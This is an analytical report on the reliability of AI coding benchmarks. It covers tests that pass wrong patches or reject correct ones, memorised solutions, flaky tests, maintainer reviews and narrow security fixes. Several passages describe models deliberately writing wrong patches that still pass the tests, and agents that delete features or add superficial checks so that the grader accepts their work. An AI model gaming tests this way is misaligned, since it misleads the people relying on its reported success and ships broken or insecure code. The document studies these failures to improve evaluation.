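Even a low rate of rejecting correct patches would change the SWE-ABS estimate. Suppose its tests catch 80% of wrong patches. If they never reject a correct one, a rejection rate of 19.8% means that about 25% of the passing patches are wrong. If they reject 10% of the correct ones, only 14% are wrong. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be higher or lower than 19.8%.

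### Tasks that accept a wrong patch

Rajan asked how many tasks have tests that a deliberately wrong patch could pass. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django or the astronomy library Astropy. A model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and had to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Another model then wrote a script to compare each passing patch with the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as "hackable" if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch.

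With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6%, but that figure counted three tasks that the attacker had passed only by submitting the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. It fell to 32.0% when the attacker could not see any of the reference patch, which is closer to a model's situation during training.

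Rajan also gives a stricter figure that counts only tasks where the difference appears on an input described in the issue. This figure is 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Tests can still accept wrong patches after a benchmark has been carefully repaired. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro to produce SWE-Bench Pro V2. In a sample of 100 V2 tasks, the tests still accepted a wrong patch from Sonnet 5.5 on 23 tasks. On another 35, they accepted a patch that Rajan could not determine to be right or wrong.

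These rates measure what the tests permit, but ordinary agents are at least trying to fix the issue. To see whether weak tests had raised agents' scores, Rajan compared results from 134 public submissions. Agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass in general. When the comparison was limited to tasks that the attacker could pass, only a modest effect remained.

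Rajan also examined patches from agents that were not trying to cheat. One set came from the training data of a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, whose developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue describes. No person labelled the cases, but a reviewing model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873 patches. When a second model also reviewed them, the figure was 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if only one did.

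### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it checked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 patches, full SWE-bench | Readers blamed weak tests for the pass | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches, Verified | Failed developers' tests that SWE-bench skips | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | the same 877 | Behaved differently from the reference patch | 29.6% |
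| Wang and colleagues | the same 877 | Wrong, estimated from 77 read by hand | 11.0% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues (UTBoost) | 11,041 patches, Verified | Failed the new tests in the later rerun | 1.0% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | the same 11,041 | Failed the new tests | 19.8% |
| Rajan | 873 patches in training data | A model judged the fix wrong | 6.9% |
| Rajan | 1,344 patches, DeepSWE | Several model reviews agreed the patch was wrong | 0.9% |
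| Rajan | 49 tasks, Verified | Accepted a deliberately wrong patch | 22.4% or 57.8% |
| Rajan | 100 tasks, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Accepted a deliberately wrong patch | 23% |

Better tools find more errors in the same patches, so a low count may only reflect a weak search. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches, and SWE-ABS's tests rejected about twenty times as many. Wang and colleagues tried two general-purpose test generators on 133 of their patches, and neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences for 56. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the number of hackable tasks.

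The last two rows of the table count tasks, and a weak test affects a score only if agents submit incorrect patches that pass it. SWE-ABS's tests rejected at least one patch on 50.2% of tasks, but only 19.8% of patches overall. The share of tasks with a rejected patch tends to grow as more agents submit patches, because each new patch is another chance to expose a gap.

The reported error rate probably depends most on the standard of correctness. DeepSWE is a 2026 benchmark of longer programming tasks, and Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five of its highest-scoring models. Of these, 542 (40%) gave different answers from the reference patch on a requirement stated in the task. Two models screened the 542 and agreed that 47 were wrong, and a strict final review confirmed 12. The published rate could have been 40%, 3.5% or 0.9%, depending on where the review stopped. Rajan reports that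 another system, TestJack, refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different models and a different rule for confirming errors.

The estimates also depend on which agent wrote the patches and which tasks it attempted. The agent that Aleithan and colleagues studied solved only about one task in eight, and a low solve rate by itself tends to raise the share of wrong patches among those that pass. On the screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they judged 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

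For SWE-bench Verified, the 11.0% from Wang and colleagues is a cautious estimate, because it counts none of the undecided patches and a stronger model than GPT-4o mini would probably have found more differences. The 19.8% from SWE-ABS covers many more patches and newer agents, but most of the rejections have not been individually confirmed. If the true share of incorrect patches among those that passed is between the two, an agent with a reported score of 75% has solved between 60% and 67% of the tasks, not counting any correct patches that the official tests rejected.

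## Audits of tests that reject correct code

The official tests also reject some correct patches, which are harder to count. A wrong patch that passes proves that the tests have a gap, but when a patch fails, the fault may lie in either the patch or the tests, so someone has to read the issue to decide which.

### Tests written for one particular change

A developer who fixes a bug usually writes the test and the fix together. Because the test is meant to show that this fix works and keeps working, it may call a helper function that the fix introduced or check the exact wording of a new error message. This does no harm inside the project, where no one is likely to submit a different fix for the same bug. But a benchmark uses the same test to grade patches by models that have never seen it, so it can reject a correct patch that lacks the helper function or words the error message differently.

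OpenAI gives two examples from SWE-bench Verified. One comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what type a value should have. The developer who added support for them put part of the work into a new function, `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name:

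`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a patch draws the right diagram but gives the function another name, the test file's import fails and Python runs none of its tests. The patch therefore fails all of them, including any for behaviour it did not change. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks in 2023, and OpenAI's reviewers screened the benchmark again in 2024, but this task remained after both screenings.

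The other example concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0 is a solution for `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` because 0^5 and 17×17 are both divisible by 17. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and extended the function to moduli that are not prime. SWE-bench gives models the text of only one issue but uses the tests for all three. OpenAI found that models often fix the missing root correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

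The Pylint task needs a looser test that checks the diagram but not the function names. Removing tests or adding the other two issues to the description could repair the SymPy task.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks whose tests reject correct code. In the 2024 screening, OpenAI's reviewers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from any one of three reviewers excluded a task, and 68.3% were excluded in all. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. They had inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents could solve, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated from that result.

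OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description left out, as in the SymPy example. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

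The 59.4% applies only to these 138 hard tasks. A test that rejects correct patches makes its task look hard, so an auditor who starts with the failures will find many such tests. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the 500. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. OpenAI says in its summary that all the flawed tasks have tests that reject correct submissions, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the two main categories, about 75 tasks.

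Even on hard tasks, reviewers can disagree about what a competent developer should infer from an issue. Brand and Denain, who were deliberately strict, rejected 35% of the tasks they inspected. They counted one task as invalid because its tests covered negative minutes as well as the negative hours mentioned in the issue.

If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without outside knowledge, the highest possible score on the benchmark without that knowledge would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

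### How memorised solutions help a model pass

A model can pass a test that requires an unstated detail if it guesses the detail, infers it from the surrounding code, or has memorized the reference patch from its training data. Memorization is a real possibility because the projects are public and half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django version numbers.

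To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for 15 turns. All three reproduced some solutions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that a reference patch had deleted. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and then reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

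Like a leaked solution, a memorised patch is still correct, but it distorts comparisons between models. On the Pylint task, a model that remembers `get_annotation` passes, while one that solves the problem its own way fails. The false rejection rate *r* therefore depends on who writes the patches, just as *f* does. On a task like this, *r* is zero for a model that copies the reference patch from memory and may be close to 100% for one that has never seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation.

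### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an automatic filter that picked out 286 suspect tasks, followed by two separate reviews of those tasks.

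In one review, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests, read the repository and study failed attempts, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail that could be inferred from nearby code. A researcher then made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

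Some of those tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that check too little and let incomplete patches pass. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. If each task counts once, under its main problem, removing this group leaves about 23% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. The two reviews therefore roughly agree on how many tasks are unfair to correct solutions, and differ mostly on how many have weak tests.

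Models can still pass some broken tasks, since a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and solutions copied from GitHub, like those that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found, may explain more.

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, has also audited SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve judged about a third of the verdicts it reviewed to be wrong, counting both correct code that was rejected and incorrect code that was accepted.

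### Loosening suspect tests and regrading old patches

Audits like these depend on how people interpret the tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, also changed the suspect tests to see whether rejected patches would then pass.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, first read each task's description and tests, without the reference patch. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer might write without having seen the tests or the original fix. A task counted as overspecified only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks classified from earlier evidence, the pair flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the models may do worse on borderline tasks.

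The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). On average, the top 30 agents on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

For the flagged tasks in Verified, Aggarwal and Hu then proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 2,186 patches by the top 30 agents that had failed the tests for the issue but broken none of the regression tests. These came from 108 tasks.
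2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened only those requirements that the issue left open. It could decline if it thought the tests were fair, and did so for 15 tasks.
3. They kept a loosened test suite only if it still failed the unfixed code and still passed the reference patch and the agents' earlier solutions.
4. They ran the 2,186 patches again.

This time 1,331 of them (61%) passed. In one Django task, a form field had to limit the length of a username, and the test required the limit to be the integer 255. Patches that stored the text "255" failed, although they produced the same web page. In a Pylint task, the user asked the developers to follow a standard that puts a program's data in `~/.local/share`. The test required a cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 agents' patches passed it, but all 30 passed the loosened version.

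Loosening tests lets more patches pass whether or not the original tests were unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu needed a comparison. They took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and forced Claude to loosen one requirement in each. Of the 417 failed patches for these tasks, 29% now passed, most of them on five tasks. The researchers examined some of those patches and found that on four of the five tasks they fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests were letting wrong patches pass. When Claude was free to decline, it left all 79 tasks unchanged, but this is weak confirmation that the original tests were fair because Claude had helped to clear them.

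If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu present this as an upper limit. The new Pylint test, for example, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a path that nothing in the issue supports. Even so, the gains are large enough to cast doubt on the assumption in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the original tests.

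### Flaky tests

A correct patch can also fail by chance if a test is flaky, meaning it can pass or fail on the same code. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times each, half the time in a fixed order and half in random order. They found 7,571 flaky tests (0.86% of the total) in 4.5% of the projects.

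In 59% of the flaky tests, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran. Usually one test changed shared state, and a later test failed because of it. Another 28% failed because of the machines or software used to run them, for instance when a package did not install. Most of the rest involved network connections or random numbers. One test shuffled a deck of cards and required the top card to change, which a fair shuffle does not guarantee.

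Rare test failures add up because a patch must pass every required test. If each of the 52 tests for a typical SWE-bench Verified task failed by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, a correct patch would be rejected about 5% of the time. Real failures are less independent. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Kapfhammer (2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, mainly because of network trouble or unstable outside services.

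The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept a pass. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied reruns in 1,960 Java projects that use GitHub's service for building and testing code automatically. Developers repeated 52,610 of about 4.9 million runs, not counting runs that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. In 68% of the repeated runs, some part both passed and failed on the same code. These were only 0.7% of all runs, but most runs were never repeated, so it is unknown how many others would have changed. More than 10,000 of the runs that changed needed at least two repeats to do so, and a few needed 20.

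Rerunning tests also makes a grader more likely to accept incorrect code. Suppose a patch contains a timing bug that makes a test fail half the time. A single run has a 50% chance of catching the bug, but a grader that accepts any pass in three tries has only a 12.5% chance. Gruber and colleagues warn that reruns can hide real bugs in this way.

A few consistent runs do not show that a test is stable. Gruber and colleagues calculated that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a test is not flaky for reasons other than test order. That many runs would have a 95% chance of exposing a test that gives its rarer result about once in 57 runs. The 20 runs that Wang and colleagues used to discard unstable tests would have only a 30% chance.

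Verdicts on SWE-bench Verified are quite stable when patches are regraded. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded the patches from 1,929 stored results of a self-improving coding agent. They graded each patch six times, three of them with very little computing power. Only two results varied between runs, both on the same task. Another 23 (1.2%) received the same verdict all six times, but that verdict differed from the original record. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which fail without a network connection, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The remaining seven disagreements had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine.

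Some evaluators cut off network access to prevent cheating, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes. They must then supply in advance any outside packages that a patch uses, and they may supply only those that the reference patch needs. Ding and colleagues tested this setup on 11 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, chosen because their reference patches changed the required packages. The reference patch passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other patches that had passed the official tests failed. All six passed once the researchers added the missing packages. On one task, three models had each chosen a library version that the reference patch did not use. We can't tell from this sample how common the problem is, but it shows that checking a grading system with only the reference patch can miss false rejections.

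### Trading one error for the other

Adding a test to a suite can only reduce the set of patches that pass, so for any given group of patches, false acceptance cannot rise and false rejection cannot fall. Removing a test has the opposite effect.

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 patches are correct, 69 pass, and 83% of those that pass are correct. Suppose stricter tests halve false acceptance from 30% to 15% but raise false rejection from 5% to 20%. Then 54 patches pass, and 89% of them are correct. A passing patch is more trustworthy, but the suite now rejects 12 correct patches instead of 3, and the pass rate goes from overstating the true success rate of 60% to understating it.

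The effect on real scores can be larger. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% to 62.2%. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the original score to 87.8%. Applying both sets of changes would give at most 71.2%, and less if some of the newly accepted patches failed the stricter tests.

How often stricter tests reject correct code depends on how they are written. Yu and colleagues had to correct overly specific tests on 53 of 500 tasks. By contrast, *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports a manual check of 66 patches rejected by newly generated tests, which found that all 66 were wrong. With a sample of that size, the true rate of mistaken rejections could still be as high as about 4%.

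Tests that record the unfixed program's behaviour can lock in the bug, as described earlier. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that added generated tests to an early repair tool. The tool then caused fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but its fixes became more complete in only two cases and less complete in two others.

Rewriting a test can make it less likely both to accept wrong code and to reject correct code, if the new version checks more of what the user asked for and less of how the developer did it. Some newer benchmarks start from this principle. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in DeepSWE are original, and that their hand-written tests check observable behaviour, whatever the implementation. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a networked game engine, 1,032 of the 1,114 tests correspond to a requirement in the task description. In 819 of the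 821 submissions that ran but failed, at least one failed test could be traced to such a requirement. Regrading all 1,210 submissions gave the same verdicts.

Longer descriptions alone are less reliable. SWE-bench Pro already adds lists of requirements and function names to its issues, yet Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged a larger share of tasks in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

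## Review of test-passing patches by maintainers and security specialists

A project might reject a patch even if it passes a fair set of tests. In several recent studies, maintainers or security specialists judged patches, or researchers built extra checks from what such experts ask for.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

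METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, but not which were written by humans and which by a model. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

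Reviewers differ in strictness, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They thought most of the others were nearly ready, rating the average human patch 90% of the way to mergeable. To allow for this, METR divided every model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

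On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all the patches, or four in ten of those that passed. The adjustment raises the 23% to about 34%, which implies that maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches for reasons beyond their usual strictness. METR rounds this 42% to "roughly half".

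Dividing by 68% gives the true share of acceptable patches only if maintainers reject good patches from models and people equally often and never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the true share is lower. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would make the gap about 15 to 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

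The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them could reflect how strict the project is or how strict the reviewer is.

Not all of the 296 AI-written patches that maintainers reviewed had passed the tests. The counts in METR's appendix add up to 265 passing patches, and the difference of 31 matches the number of failing patches that maintainers reviewed as a side check. Press reports can give the impression that all 296 passed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, for example, correctly reports that maintainers reviewed 296 patches, and then that they would reject about half of those that passed.

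That check tested METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every failing patch. The 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers considered a failing patch valid for only one task. METR did not choose these patches at random, so they are weak evidence against Aggarwal and Hu's higher estimate.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or it contains bugs.
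- **Damage to other code:** the patch resolves the issue but breaks something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch works but is, for example, too long or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two are false acceptances, because a badly written patch may still behave correctly on every input. The share of passing patches that maintainers rejected, six in ten, is therefore not an estimate of how many were wrong. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, which check only behaviour, rejected 19.8% of passing patches from a different group of agents.

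The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, although many patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

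Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates. METR considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise and resubmit when asked for changes. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every pull request. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the merge rates may be out of date.

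In an earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's own staff, who were not maintainers of the projects, reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one lacked part of the core functionality. The reviewers estimated that a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

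The 2025 tasks were much larger, with human patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, which the 2026 maintainers ignored. These differences, and the tiny sample, may explain much of why the 2025 reviewers found no mergeable patches and the 2026 maintainers found four in ten.

### Requirements that come up in review

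Maintainers often ask for something that the issue never mentioned. One contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of saved data. The first version worked, but it changed a public format that other people's programs might rely on, so a reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead. Both versions would pass a test of the new feature alone.

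He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, turned requests like this into tests. They used language models to extract requirements from real review comments and to find places in other projects where the same requirement would make sense. A model then planted a bug there and wrote two sets of tests, one for the bug and one for the requirement. In one task, an export function silently accepts data types it cannot handle. The fix must raise an error, and to meet the review requirement, the error message must name the unsupported type.

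Each of the 303 tasks comes with a patch that passes only the first set of tests and another that passes both sets. This confirms that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that a patch can do both. The researchers inspected all the final tasks by hand.

Four models attempted every task after reading both the issue and the requirement. Of their 644 patches that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 67 of 227 such patches (30%). Its patches met 82% of the requirements about distinguishing missing values from empty ones, but only 63% of those that called for extending a fix beyond the reported case. Earlier sections described the same weakness in SWE-bench patches.

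When the models were given only the issue, about 49% of the patches that fixed the bug broke the requirement. This setup is closer to an ordinary SWE-bench task, but it is a less fair test, because nobody can be expected to guess that an error message must name the data type. The 34% found when the models were given the requirement is better evidence of a real shortcoming.

GPT-5.5 met both conditions on 53% of the tasks with the requirement stated and 41% without it. But all four models fixed fewer bugs when the requirement was stated, with declines ranging from slight to substantial. GPT-5.4-mini's bug-fix rate fell from 72% to 62%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

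Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary patches would fail review. He, Wang and colleagues kept a task only if some natural fix would break the requirement, which isn't the case for many real issues. The researchers also filtered out reviewers' requests that no test can easily check, such as requests for clearer names.

### Security fixes that stop only the reported crash

Security researchers usually demonstrate a vulnerability with a proof of concept, an input that triggers it, often by crashing the program. Several benchmarks count a patch as correct if that input no longer causes a crash. This check is as narrow as the single test for `kernS`, and the consequences can be worse because an attacker will try other inputs.

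*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine runs. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. In one kind of assignment, it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine still handled the arguments as if they were packed, so it used an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

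The developers corrected the compiler's count. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array, which stopped the reported crash. But the agent added the check to only one of the routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment could still cause the same faulty read. And if the first argument happened to be an array, the check passed and the program used that array's contents as the full list of arguments, silently producing a wrong result instead of crashing.

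To find out how common such fixes are, Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks from real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They also wrote a reference patch for each task by hand. They judged the agents' patches as follows:

1. A fuzzer, which is a program that generates large numbers of inputs, produced variations on the original proof of concept. Any that crashed the unfixed program but not the reference version had to be harmless after the agent's patch too.
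2. On inputs that crashed neither version, the patched program had to give the same output as the reference version.
3. The patched program had to pass every project test that the reference version passed.

Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% met all three conditions. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%. Of its 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed the fuller checks, 41 only added a check near the crash site. Other agents removed the feature. Buttercup, for example, prevented an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. A decade earlier, GenProg had also produced patches that deleted functionality instead of fixing the bug.

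Comparing a patch's outputs with those of a reference patch can reject valid alternatives, as it did in some SWE-bench studies. Shen and colleagues therefore read all 18 of Codex's patches that had failed only the output comparison, and found that none fixed the vulnerability properly. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that had met every condition left part of the underlying problem in place, which would lower Codex's true score to about 55%.

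The gap between how often patches stop the crash and how often they fix the bug is probably smaller for vulnerabilities in general than for the ones Shen and colleagues studied. They chose cases where the correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so that an agent could not find it by following the report.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026) did not select for this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, but still found a large gap. They collected 112 security-related bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and judged patches by the tests the developers had added with their own fixes.

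| Agent or model | Stops the original crash | Passes the fuller checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Le and colleagues) | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Le and colleagues) | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Le and colleagues) | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Average of 11 agents (Shen and colleagues) | 83.1% | 45.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (Shen and colleagues) | 97.2% | 59.2% |

The two studies used different tasks and checks, so the rows are comparable only within each study. In Le and colleagues' data, the projects' existing test suites did little to distinguish the patches. About 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them, yet a third of its patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests.

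One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of numbers between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated an array as text. A defensive patch that rejected any mixture of types would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But it would also break working programs, because PHP is meant to accept a number together with a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`. The developers' new test includes that call.

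The new tests in these projects can also be too narrow, like those in SWE-bench. Le and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not have the rejected patches reviewed, so some of that third may be valid fixes that differ from the developers' own.

### 1Password's study of six vulnerabilities

1Password, which sells password managers and other security software, published a less favourable result in August 2026. It has a commercial interest in drawing attention to security risks, but it released all the patches and the software used to judge them, so others can check its work.

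1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. All six were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

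Of the remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without side effects. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a Java framework, user input could reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the input, which blocks the known attack, but replacing the component with a restricted one is safer.

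These are shares of all patches, whether or not they had passed a test, so they don't measure false acceptance. The researchers also made the tasks hard on purpose by picking vulnerabilities that needed complex fixes and including wrong information about the cause in some prompts. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with correct information and fell to 15% with incorrect information. 1Password later added that, according to feedback it received, its restrictions may have held the models back.

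Security specialists did not judge most of the patches themselves. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had the two models grade each other's patches and their own, then averaged the grades. The system flagged disagreements between the models for human review. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) argues that the results are worthless because, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. If the graders did miss that many, the true share of clean fixes is probably below 26%, unless they also reported many defects that weren't there. Either way, the exact percentages deserve less trust than those from PatchBench, which are based on running the patched programs.

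### Maintainability, speed and memory

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The newer Claude model solved 133 tasks and the older one 108, while the newer DeepSeek model solved 133 and the older one 79.

A newer model may also solve harder tasks, which need longer and messier patches. To avoid penalizing it for that, Sun and colleagues compared each pair of models only on tasks both had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They used two programs to scan the code for security, reliability and maintenance problems, and measured processor time and peak memory over five runs of the tests.

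Scanner results did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the older and newer models. Processor time differed only slightly, and in opposite directions for Claude and DeepSeek, while the newer models used slightly more memory. The newer models passed more tests but showed no measurable improvement in these other respects.

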